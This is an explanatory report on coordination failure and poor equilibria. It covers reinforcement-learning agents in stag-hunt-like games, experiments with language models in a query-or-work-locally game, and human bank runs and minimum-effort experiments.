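# How learning agents settle together on a poor equilibrium, and how reinforcement keeps them there

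## Games with several stable outcomes, and agents that learn from reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs that choose actions) learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents can settle into a pattern of behaviour in which none of them can get more reward by changing alone, even though another equally stable pattern would give them all more. In collective early exit, for example, every agent leaves a joint task early because the others do.

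In the exit game, two agents each choose to stay with a joint task or exit, without seeing the other's choice. An agent that exits gets a payoff of 6 whatever its partner does. An agent that stays gets 10 if its partner also stays and 0 if its partner exits. The numbers are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. Each cell of the table lists agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 stays | Agent 2 exits |
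|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 stays** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Agent 1 exits** | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

A payoff is the number an agent receives from a combination of actions, and a strategy is the agent's rule for choosing its action. In this game, a strategy is a probability of staying. A set of strategies, one per agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026) checks for equilibria in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* by holding the partner's action fixed and finding the reply with the highest payoff. If both agents stay, one that switched to exiting would get 6 instead of 10, so "both stay" is an equilibrium. If both exit, one that switched to staying would get 0 instead of 6, so "both exit" is also an equilibrium. The two outcomes where only one agent stays are not equilibria, because that agent would get 6 instead of 0 by exiting.

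There is a third equilibrium, in which each agent stays with probability 0.6. Staying then earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, the same as exiting, so neither agent has a reason to change. This equilibrium is unstable, because staying earns more than exiting if the partner's probability of staying rises even slightly above 0.6, and less if it falls below. The probability 0.6 is the game's staying threshold.

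"Both exit" is an equilibrium even though both agents would prefer 10 to 6. The definition compares an outcome only with those that one agent can bring about alone, and neither agent alone can move the pair from exiting to staying.

### The stag hunt

The exit game is a version of the stag hunt, the classic game of this form. The John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag* traces it to a 1755 passage in which Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined early hunters stalking a stag together until one leaves to catch a hare. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), the philosopher Brian Skyrms assigns a payoff of 3 to hunting hare, whatever the others do, 4 to hunting stag together, and 0 to hunting stag alone. Some writers call the stag hunt the assurance game, because each hunter needs some assurance that the other will hunt stag before doing so is worth the risk.

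Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's two men rowing a boat, where one man's effort is wasted if the other rests his oar. Hume also thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand could not. An exit game with more players supports his view. Suppose that staying gives a reward of 10 if every partner stays and 0 otherwise, and that each partner independently stays nine times in ten. With one partner, the average reward for staying is 9. With five equally reliable partners, it is 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, which is less than the 6 from leaving.

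Peysakhovich and Lerer's *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) gives the general condition for two agents as a > b ≥ d > c. Here a is an agent's payoff when both take the risky action, b when it plays safe and its partner takes the risk, d when both play safe, and c when it takes the risk alone. The exit game meets this condition, with a = 10, b = 6, d = 6 and c = 0.

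The agents' interests in this game are close but not identical, because when one stays and the other leaves, one gets 0 and the other 6. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward in every outcome, so their interests never conflict, but they can still get stuck in a poor equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, give a two-action example in which both agents receive x if they both choose the first action, y if they both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. With x = 10 and y = 6, both matching outcomes are equilibria, so the agents can get stuck receiving 6 each when they could receive 10.

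### Learning from reward

The agents described so far could see the payoff table, but a reinforcement learner usually can't. It acts, receives a reward (what game theorists call a payoff), and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divides the methods into those that estimate the value of actions and those that adjust the agent's behaviour directly.

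Q-learning is the best-known method of estimating values. The agent keeps a number Q(a) for each action a, its current estimate of what that action pays. After taking the action and receiving reward r, it applies the update

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and α sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once. (In tasks with many steps, the rule adds to r the discounted value of the best action in the situation that follows. The exit game ends after one choice, so r is enough.)

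Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 starts with both estimates at 5. It stays, the partner leaves, and the reward is 0, so the estimate for staying falls to 5 + 0.1 × (0 − 5) = 4.5. If the agent stays again and the partner stays too, the estimate rises to 4.5 + 0.1 × (10 − 4.5) = 5.05. Over many rounds with a partner that stays half the time, Q(stay) fluctuates around 5, while Q(exit) approaches 6.

A policy gradient method directly adjusts the probabilities in an agent's strategy, which is called its policy. Suppose the agent stays with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number. At θ = 0, p is 0.5, and raising θ raises p. If the partner stays with probability q, the agent's expected reward is 10pq + 6(1 − p). The slope of this reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(10q − 6), and the method moves θ in the direction of the slope. When both agents stay with probability 0.5, the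 slope is 0.25 × (5 − 6) = −0.25. With a step size of 1, θ falls from 0 to −0.25, and the probability of staying falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

The agent can't compute this slope, because it knows neither q nor the payoffs. REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy gradient methods, estimates it from experience. After each round it changes θ in proportion to the reward times a factor for the action just taken, which here is 1 − p for staying and −p for exiting. At p = 0.5, a round in which both stay pushes θ up by 5, a round in which the agent exits pushes it down by 3, and a round in which the agent stays alone leaves it unchanged, because the reward is 0. If the partner stays half the time, the pushes average −0.25 per round, which equals the slope. Practical versions first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as an estimate of the usual reward. As Amato explains, this makes the slope estimate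 less noisy without changing its average.

Both kinds of learner depend on exploration, which means trying actions that currently look inferior to learn what rewards they give. After its bad first round, the Q-learner estimates staying at 4.5 and exit at 5. If it always took the action with the higher estimate, it would exit from then on. The estimate for exit would never fall below 5, because exit gives 6, and the estimate for staying would remain at 4.5, because an estimate changes only when the agent takes that action. The agent also couldn't tell from its rewards that its partner had started to stay, because exit gives 6 whatever the partner does.

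One common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with some small probability ε. Claus and Boutilier use Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T). The lower the "temperature" T, the more the estimates matter. If the estimates are 4.5 for staying and 5 for the other action, the agent stays about 38% of the time at T = 1 and less than 1% of the time at T = 0.1. Designers usually start with a high T and lower it over time, so that the agent samples widely at first and later acts on what it has found. This is safe enough for a single agent in a fixed environment, because Q-learning reaches the true values provided the agent keeps trying every action and α shrinks slowly.

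### Partners who learn too

The simplest way to combine several learners is to let each run its own algorithm as if it were alone. Claus and Boutilier call such an agent an independent learner. It learns from its own actions and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. In the exit game, it keeps one estimate for staying and one for exit, and no record of what its partner did.

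A learning agent can correctly treat its partner as part of the environment as long as the partner's strategy stays fixed. Garrido-Merchán states that if all the other agents hold their strategies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the solution to that problem is its best reply to them. When all the agents learn at once, this condition fails, and the problem each agent faces keeps changing as the others learn.

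For example, suppose the partner has been staying 80% of the time, so that Q(stay) has settled near 8. The partner then learns to stay only 40% of the time. Staying is now worth 4 and exit is the better action, but with α = 0.1 the agent needs about seven more rounds of staying, on average, before its estimate drops below 6. By then the partner may have changed its behavior again. Policy gradient learners have the same difficulty. In the example above, exit was better than staying by 1 when both agents stayed half the time. After one step lowers each agent's probability of staying to 0.44, exit is better by about 1.6, even though the payoffs in the table are the same.

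A fixed learning rate helps an agent adapt to changes in its partner's behavior, because it gives recent rewards more weight than old ones. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh recommend it over a plain average for this reason when the true values of actions drift. It does not affect which outcome the two agents settle on.

Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which observe the other agent, estimate a value for every combination of actions, and count how often the partner has chosen each action. In a game where the reward is 10 when the two agents match and 0 when they don't, the joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat faster. The exit game shows why. A joint-action learner estimates a value of 10 for staying together and 0 for staying alone, but to choose an action it must weight those values by how often the partner stays. The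 result is close to the average reward that an independent learner already estimates. Both kinds of learner settled on an equilibrium in these shared-reward games, but neither was guaranteed to settle on the best one.

Designers can also train the agents jointly, usually in a simulator, where the training algorithm may use information that no single agent will have after training. The agents commonly share parameters, which means they all use one neural network that is updated with each agent's experience. Amato notes that such agents can still behave differently, because they observe different things or because the network receives a label identifying the agent it is acting for. In the exit game, sharing parameters without labels gives both agents the same θ, so p and q are always equal, but both agents can still drift towards exit.

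Joint training comes with some guarantees, but they don't ensure that agents reach the best outcome. When all agents share one reward and update at the same time on the same experience, the team's policy gradient splits exactly into the gradients that the agents would compute separately. The process converges, but only to a local optimum, a point that no small adjustment improves. Amato writes that theory guarantees only "some Nash equilibrium (which could be good or bad)" for a family of methods in which agents update one after another.

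Researchers now apply these methods to language models too. In work that Amato describes, they train several models as a team. Each model's prompt is its observation, its complete response is a single action, and all the models receive one joint reward. The researchers use a policy gradient, with a baseline computed from a group of sampled responses. Amato thinks the known difficulties of learning together remain when the agents are language models. This seems right, since the arithmetic above does not depend on what produces the actions.

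Peysakhovich and Lerer argue that changing partners and poor equilibria are separate problems for learning agents. Partners who keep changing make learning noisy and may stop it from converging, which is a problem for algorithm design. Having several equilibria is a property of the game, so even a learner that converges smoothly can settle on a poor one. In their experiments with simple stag hunts, policy gradient learners often ended at the worse equilibrium.

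*Learning to Coordinate*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a learner that updates its value estimates as above and after every round shifts a little probability towards whichever action looks best. Two such learners play a game in which they must both go shopping or both go to the football. In all eight runs shown, they learned to coordinate, and the strategies they happened to start with determined which of the two outcomes they reached.

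In the exit game, unlike that one, it is clear which outcome the agents should want. Why, then, do learners so often reach "both exit" when "both stay" gives each of them a higher payoff, and why do they remain there even after a change that would have prevented this outcome if it had come earlier? Risk dominance, the advantage that the safer action has against an unpredictable partner, partly explains the first problem. This report calls the second lock-in. Skyrms illustrates it with the stag hunt. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare gives the highest payoff, and a group that strays a little from that state soon returns to it.

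## When a shared outcome counts as a poor equilibrium

Two agents that both leave a joint task may be stuck in a bad outcome, or they may be doing as well as the task allows. They are in a poor equilibrium if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome is an equilibrium, so no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone.
2. The game has another equilibrium.
3. The other equilibrium pays every agent more.

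In the exit game, "both exit" meets all three conditions, because "both stay" is also an equilibrium and gives each agent 10 instead of 6. The unstable equilibrium at the staying threshold also qualifies, because its average payoff is only 6.

The requirement that every agent gain rules out many equilibria in games that have several. In the battle of the sexes, which Garrido-Merchán works through, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other the football. Meeting at the opera gives the opera fan 2 and the football fan 1, meeting at the football reverses these payoffs, and going to different places gives both nothing. Neither meeting is a poor equilibrium, because moving to the other would make one person worse off. The game also has an equilibrium in which each person goes to their own favourite two times in three. This equilibrium is poor, because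 they miss each other five times in nine and average 0.67 each, less than either would get at either meeting. A report that two learners "converged to an equilibrium" of this game therefore doesn't show whether they reached a poor one.

A common measure called NashConv adds up what each agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. It is zero at both "both exit" and "both stay", so it can be used to confirm that an outcome is an equilibrium, but not that the equilibrium is poor. Showing that an equilibrium is poor requires finding a better one.

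### How far below the best outcome an equilibrium can lie

The search is easier in a common-payoff game, because the best joint outcome is always an equilibrium. All the agents receive the same reward, so if one could gain by leaving that outcome, they would all gain, and it would not have been the best. Any equilibrium that pays less than the best outcome is therefore a poor one.

Garrido-Merchán uses a game with two agents and two actions to prove that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily far below the best outcome. Each agent receives 0 if both choose action 0, K if both choose action 1, and −P if their choices differ, where K and P are positive. The outcome (0, 0) is an equilibrium because an agent that switched alone would get −P instead of 0. The best outcome is (1, 1), where each agent gets K. Since K can be any positive number, the gap between the two outcomes has no upper limit.

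The proof shows that such equilibria exist, but learners may still avoid them. In this game, action 1 is the better choice whenever the probability that the partner takes it is above P/(K + 2P). With K = 10 and P = 5, the threshold is 25%. With K = 1,000 and the same P, it is about 0.5%, so a bigger prize makes the poor equilibrium easier to leave.

The safer action in this game is also the better one, although Garrido-Merchán describes the two as conflicting. When K = 10 and P = 5, against a partner equally likely to take either action, action 1 earns 2.5 on average and action 0 earns −2.5. A conflict requires either separate payoffs, as in the exit game, or more than two actions, as in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game.

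### Failures that look similar

In a social dilemma, the best outcome for the group is not an equilibrium, because each agent gains by departing from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Each agent scores higher by defecting, whatever its partner does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is bad for both agents, but they have no better equilibrium to move to. Even if both began to cooperate, either could gain 2 by defecting alone. In the exit game, however, two agents that both began to stay would have no reason to stop. Changing what agents expect of each other can therefore be enough to fix a poor equilibrium, while a one-off social dilemma needs different payoffs or rules.

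Some researchers use "social dilemma" more broadly. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) count the stag hunt as one in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. They write R for the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, S for cooperating alone and T for defecting alone. Their definition requires R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S. The exit game, with R = 10, P = 6, S = 0 and T = 6, qualifies because P > S. The inequality that matters here is T > R, which holds in the prisoner's dilemma, where T is 5 and R is 3, but not in the exit game.

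A single learner can also get stuck in a local optimum on its own. If the Q-learner that gave up on staying after one bad round had a partner that always stayed, it would get 6 when it could get 10 by staying. That outcome wouldn't be an equilibrium, because the learner could do better by changing only its own action.

The difference is less clear when one algorithm controls both agents. In the game from the proof, with K = 10 and P = 5, suppose both agents start at action 0 and the algorithm gradually raises the probability ε with which each takes action 1. The average reward is 20ε² − 10ε, which is negative for ε between 0 and 0.5, so the poor equilibrium is also a local optimum of the joint problem. But a central controller can escape it by trying the pair (1, 1) once, which separate learners can do only if they happen to choose action 1 at the same time.

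Agents can also fail because they have learned different conventions. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run settles on the first symbol and another on the second. Both pairs score 1, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0. Neither convention is poor, because both earn the maximum score, and the mismatched pair isn't in equilibrium, because either agent could raise the score to 1 by switching symbols. Researchers detect this problem with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs. Cross-play wouldn't reveal a poor equilibrium that both runs share. If two runs of the exit game both ended in exit, agents swapped between them would still get 6.

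Some learners never settle. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser would always have won by showing the other side, so agents that always choose a definite side keep cycling. Their reward curves can still look flat. In one of Garrido-Merchán's simulations of a zero-sum game, the measured distance from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.202 over 2,000 steps while the average reward stayed at zero. A steady reward is therefore weak evidence that agents have reached an equilibrium.

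Finally, the designer may have set the reward badly. Suppose that staying in the exit game takes ten steps and each step subtracts 0.5 from an agent's reward. Staying together then gives each agent 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 6 from exiting. "Both exit" becomes the only equilibrium and the best outcome available to the agents. The designer may still want the task finished, but better coordination won't get it done.

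### A game whose category depends on one cost

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which a single number determines which of these problems the agents have. Each of two agents has a list of options with visible values, and one option on each list is secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner can discover that option, by making a query at a cost k, and the partner can then post a warning. An agent that queries also gives up the chance to answer an easy local question worth 0.35. At the end, each agent picks an option from its own list. It gets 0.15 for picking the most valuable safe option, and both agents get a further 0.50 if both do so.

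To find the equilibria, Malenfant assumes that an agent picks correctly if its partner queried and incorrectly if not. The table gives one agent's payoff.

| | Partner queries | Partner works locally |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent queries** | 0.65 − k | −k |
| **Agent works locally** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

"Both work locally" is always an equilibrium, because an agent that queried alone would get −k instead of 0.35. "Both query" is an equilibrium only if 0.65 − k is at least 0.50, so k must be at most 0.15. Both agents get more from "both query" than from "both work locally" if k is below 0.30, because 0.65 − k is then more than 0.35.

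When k is below 0.15, the game has the same structure as the exit game, and mutual local work is a poor equilibrium. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would still be better off if both queried, but each would gain by stopping, so the game is a social dilemma. When k is above 0.30, mutual local work is the best joint outcome. An observer who saw both agents working locally couldn't tell these cases apart without knowing k.

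The better equilibrium is hard to reach even when the penalty for querying, k, is small. Querying raises an agent's expected reward only if its partner queries with a probability above (0.35 + k)/0.50, which is 70% when k = 0 and 90% when k = 0.10. In larger groups, each agent must query even more often, because the 0.50 depends on every agent querying. With ten agents and k = 0.10, each would have to query about 98.8% of the time.

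Malenfant had five language models play the two-agent game at nine costs, with 45 episodes at each cost. The table shows how often the models queried at four of those costs.

| Model | k = 0 | k = 0.15 | k = 0.30 | k = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.9% | 70.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 86.7% | 45.6% | 13.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.7% | 52.2% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Fable 5 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
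| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 48.9% | 35.6% | 20.0% | 24.4% |

All five models queried less as the query penalty k rose, but they did not switch to local work at the point self-interest alone would predict. GPT-5.6 Sol still queried 80% of the time at k = 0.25, where local work gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. It behaved more as if it were choosing between both agents querying and both working locally, which are equally good at k = 0.30.

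Fable 5 switched to local work much earlier. Its pairs never achieved team success at any query cost, and even when querying was free, useful warnings got through in only 5.6% of cases. The assumption behind the payoff table therefore didn't hold for this model, even though its low query rate at a cost of 0.05 or 0.10 looks like a poor equilibrium. Muse Spark 1.1 is also hard to classify, because it increasingly gave invalid answers as the cost rose and never earned the local reward.

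In a separate test, Malenfant scripted the partner to cooperate and varied the model's share of the team reward. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should start to query when its share exceeds 0.35 + k. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 differed from this prediction by an average of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030, respectively. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written explanations, it often put the partner's safety above the small private gain.

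These tests measure how finished models respond to incentives. The models did not learn the game together, so the results can't show whether joint training would lead them to the poor equilibrium or keep them there.

In another experiment, Malenfant used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions in light of its scores, on the standard version of the game, where the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Muse Spark 1.1 discovered this pattern, and its team success rose from 22.2% to 100% while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Two agents that use the pattern can answer their local questions, avoid the unsafe options and collect 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00 each without querying. Mutual querying at k = 0.10 yields only 0.55, so not querying is no longer a failure. The same instructions succeeded 12.5% of the time when Malenfant removed the pattern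 and never when it was reversed.

### Borderline cases

Leaving early in the centipede game isn't a poor equilibrium, though it looks just like collective early exit. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both piles and gives the other player the choice. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the game with real money in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). In their four-move version, a first player who takes at once gets $0.40 and leaves the other $0.10. If both players always pass, the first gets $6.40 and the second gets $1.60.

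The player with the last move should take, because taking gives $3.20 and passing gives $1.60. The other player, expecting this, should take one move earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to the first move. Every equilibrium of this game ends with the first player taking immediately, so no better equilibrium exists. Yet McKelvey and Palfrey observed 662 games, and only 37 ended at the first move. In 23, both players passed every time. They explained this with a model in which a small share of players are altruists who always pass, which gives selfish players a reason to pass for a while too. If they are right, the game people were playing differed somewhat from the one defined by the monetary payoffs.

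A small change to the payoffs would make early exit a poor equilibrium. Suppose that passing to the end paid both players $6.40. Always passing would then be an equilibrium. Exiting on the first turn would be one too, because if both players planned to take at every turn, a first player who passed would get $0.20 instead of $0.40.

The definition of a poor equilibrium counts only the payoffs of the agents in the game, so the public may benefit when those agents fail to coordinate. Price collusion is an example. Suppose two sellers with no costs each set a whole-number price from 1 to 10. One buyer buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the revenue if they tie. If both charge 8, each gets 4, which is good for both sellers, but it isn't an equilibrium because either could get 7 by cutting its price to 7. If both charge 1, each gets 0.5, and a seller that raised its price would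 get nothing, so this is an equilibrium. Both charging 2 is also an equilibrium, though only just, because each gets 1 and would still get 1 by undercutting. By the three conditions, then, charging 1 is a poor equilibrium for the sellers, even though it is the best possible outcome for the buyer.

Pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error often end up with high prices in simulations. In *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) argue that when the learners have no memory of past prices, this happens because they haven't finished learning. They study a class of games that includes price competition and the prisoner's dilemma. They prove that if exploration is rare but never stops, the only outcome that lasts in the long run is the strict equilibrium, in which any agent that changes its action alone does worse. In the price example, both sellers charge 1 at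 this equilibrium. Their simulations with a small, constant rate of exploration reached it when the learners' discount factor, the weight they give to future reward, was below 0.75. The proof concerns the long run, and a real pricing system might stop exploring well before then.

Whether an outcome counts as a poor equilibrium can depend on whether the agents remember past prices. Xu and Zhao contrast their case with a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, whose algorithms had access to the previous period's prices and seemed to punish price cuts. If a price cut today brings low prices for a long time afterwards, a patient seller may do better by keeping the price high. A high price can then be a true equilibrium, and permanent price competition becomes a poor one for the sellers.

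Finally, a cautious outcome may be right because partners really are unreliable. Suppose that, in the exit game, an agent that tries to stay succeeds only half the time and otherwise drops out with the exit payoff of 6. Even if its partner always tries to stay, an agent that succeeds in staying gets only 5 on average, so exit is the better choice and "both try to stay" is not an equilibrium. If attempts succeed 80% of the time, that average rises to 8, and "both exit" is a poor equilibrium again. An agent that has learned only from its rewards can't easily tell a partner that is unable to stay from one that has learned not to. The definition depends on what the partner could do, so a low rate of staying during training doesn't show whether "both exit" is a poor equilibrium.

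The same point holds in Garrido-Merchán's example of two rescuers, which is a common-payoff game. A victim is behind one of two doors, and each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The rescuers score 10 if both choose the correct door and −10 if both choose the wrong one, and they take a penalty if they choose different doors. When the penalty is 20, following the signals gives an average score of −0.4, while ignoring them and always entering the same door gives 0. A central planner who saw both signals would average 6, but the rescuers can't share their signals, so the gap of 6 between the planner's score and theirs isn't evidence of a poor equilibrium.

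When the penalty is 2, following the signals together gives an average of 5.36. Always entering the same door is not an equilibrium in this case, because a rescuer who switched to following the signals alone would raise the average from 0 to 2. When the penalty is 10, following the signals together still gives 2.8, but a rescuer who switched alone would lower the average from 0 to −2. Always entering the same door is a poor equilibrium only in this middle case.

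## Coordination failure among people: bank runs and minimum-effort experiments

Economists studied poor equilibria long before anyone trained software agents together, and their best-known example is the bank run. Depositors withdraw their savings early because they expect other depositors to do the same, and their combined withdrawals can cause a sound bank to fail.

The standard model of bank runs comes from Diamond and Dybvig (1983), *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. A bank takes deposits that people may withdraw at any time and puts the money into long-term investments, which pay well only if the bank holds them to maturity. Some depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. The bank can't check who needs the money, so it must let every depositor choose when to withdraw.

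Diamond (2007) gives a numerical version in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*. One hundred people deposit $1 each, and the bank invests the $100. Each dollar invested is worth $1 after one period and $2 after two. Twenty-five depositors will turn out to need their money after the first period. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws then, and divides whatever is left at the end among those who wait. If only the 25 withdraw, the bank sells $32 of its investments to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, and each of the 75 who waited gets $1.81. People who dislike risk prefer this to holding the investment themselves, because they get more than $1 if they turn out to need the money early.

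The payment for waiting depends on how many people withdraw early.

| Early withdrawals | Each early withdrawer gets | Each depositor who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.28 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.28 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.28 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 100 | $1.28 for the first 78 in line | nothing |

If the patient depositors expect only the 25 to withdraw, they wait, because $1.81 is more than $1.28. If they expect everyone to withdraw, they join the line, because the bank will have nothing left for anyone who waits. Both expectations come true once people act on them, so there is one equilibrium in which all the patient depositors wait and another in which everyone withdraws. The tipping point is 56.25 early withdrawals, so waiting is the better choice as long as more than about 58% of the patient depositors wait. This is close to the 60% staying threshold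 in the exit game.

The run is a poor equilibrium by the definition given earlier. Each depositor has about a 78% chance of getting $1.28 and otherwise gets almost nothing, for an average of $1. Diamond and Dybvig point out that this is worse than having no bank, since anyone who held the investment directly would get at least $1 for certain. In the exit game, a player who leaves gets 6 whatever the partner does, but a depositor who withdraws late may get nothing, so anyone who expects a run has a reason to hurry.

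Almost anything can start a run, provided that everyone sees it and knows that the others see it too. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly. Even readers who know that the story is false may withdraw, because they expect other readers to. A small scare isn't enough, though. A patient depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still does better by waiting. (When depositors each have slightly different information, the theory of global games can predict which outcome they reach.)

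### Suspending withdrawals and insuring deposits

A bank can prevent a run by announcing that it will stop payments after a certain number of withdrawals. If it pays only the first 25 people who ask, the other $68 stays invested, and anyone who waits gets $1.81 however long the line is. In this example, any limit from 25 to 56 withdrawals works. Patient depositors then have no reason to run, so the bank never has to stop payments.

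The number of people who need their money early varies. If 35 need it and the bank stops paying after 25, ten of them go without. Diamond and Dybvig prove that when this number is uncertain, no contract a bank can offer on its own achieves the best possible risk sharing, because the bank pays people in the order they arrive, before it knows how many will come.

Deposit insurance avoids this. The government promises that depositors will get what the bank owes them, and it can raise the money by taxing everyone, including people who have already withdrawn. Waiting is then safe, so nobody runs. If the number of genuine early withdrawals is known, the government never has to collect the tax. A private insurer would have to hold large reserves to make the same promise believable. The equivalent in the exit game is to guarantee 10 to any agent that stays, even if its partner leaves. Staying would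 then be better than exit whatever the partner did, so two agents that understood this would both stay and never need the guarantee.

The usual objection to deposit insurance is that it encourages risk-taking, because depositors who can't lose have little reason to care what the bank does with their money, and the bank can gamble at the insurer's expense. The 1983 model can't be used to judge how serious this problem is, because its only investment is riskless. Diamond and Dybvig concede this in their conclusion, and expect that insurance would need to be accompanied by bank regulation. The objection matters in practice because many governments adopted deposit insurance. According to a critical article from the Cato Institute, the number of countries with explicit deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after the paper appeared, and the paper almost certainly contributed to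 the increase.

### Economies that rest at a low level of activity

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, describe how a whole economy can stay in a poor equilibrium without a panic. Their main condition is strategic complementarity, which means that each person's best level of effort rises when other people's effort rises. If people also benefit directly from each other's effort, any equilibrium with more effort is better for everyone than one with less.

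One of their examples simplifies a 1982 model by Peter Diamond (not the Diamond of the bank-run model). People decide whether to make a good they can't use themselves, and must then find someone to swap with. Suppose each producer meets one other person at random, a swap is worth 10, and the good costs 1 to make for a fifth of the people and 5 for the rest. If everyone produces, every producer finds a partner, and even those with high costs gain 5. If only the low-cost fifth produce, a producer finds a partner one time in five, so producing brings in 2 on average, which covers a cost of 1 but not 5. The economy can therefore stay at a fifth of its possible output, although everyone would gain if all produced.

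Complementarity alone doesn't guarantee several equilibria. Cooper and John show that each person's best effort must also rise at least one for one with everyone else's at some level of effort. If it always rises by only half as much, there is a single equilibrium, but people still amplify each other's changes. A change that would by itself raise everyone's effort by 1 ends up raising it by 2, because each person responds to the others' increases.

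It is harder to show that real slumps work like this. Clerc and Dos Santos Ferreira (2024) report in *Imperfect coordination in DSGE models* that economists have struggled to fit coordination failure into mainstream macroeconomic models. The laboratory evidence is much more direct. Most of it comes from a game closely related to another of Cooper and John's examples, in which output depends on the lowest effort anyone puts in.

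### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had each member of a group pick a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. The number stands for effort, and each player earned

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number)

If everyone picks 7, each player earns $1.30. If everyone picks 1, each earns $0.70. Any number that they all pick is an equilibrium. Picking one number higher than the rest costs a player $0.10 and leaves the minimum unchanged, while picking one lower saves $0.10 but loses $0.20 because the minimum falls. The game has seven such equilibria, and in six of them each player earns less than $1.30.

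Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds and learned the lowest number chosen in their group after each one. From the fourth round on, that number was 1 in every group. By the tenth round, 72% of the players chose 1. Pairs who kept the same partner did far better, and 12 of the 14 pairs reached 7. In the final round, they also chose higher numbers than players whose partners kept changing.

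*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from this and several similar experiments. The table shows the groups' results in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
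| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Some rows have few groups, but the pattern is clear. One reason for it, as in the exit game with more players, is that a larger group needs more reliable members. Suppose that people consider only 7 and 1. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else does too and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 always earns $0.70. Choosing 7 therefore earns more on average if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. A single partner has to be only 50% likely to choose 7 to reach that threshold, while each of 14 independent partners has to be about 95% likely to.

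This explains why people in large groups are cautious, but not why they end up at the lowest choice, 1, when many start well above it. A player who picks 7 when the lowest number is 4 earns $0.70 and can see that picking 4 would have earned $1.00, so a lower choice looks sensible next time. Weber models each player as moving part of the way from their last choice towards the last minimum, with some random variation. If three players chose 7, 6 and 4 and each moves halfway, their next choices are 5.5, 5 and 4, before rounding to whole numbers.

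Without the random variation, this rule would bring everyone to 4 and stop there. The variation takes the group lower because a player who strays down to 3 sets a new minimum that leads the others to choose lower numbers, while one who strays up to 5 loses $0.10 and doesn't change the minimum. If each player strays downwards in one round out of twenty, at least one player will do so in about 10% of rounds in a pair, and in about 54% in a group of 15. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, also explains the original results as gradual adaptation by people unsure what the others will do.

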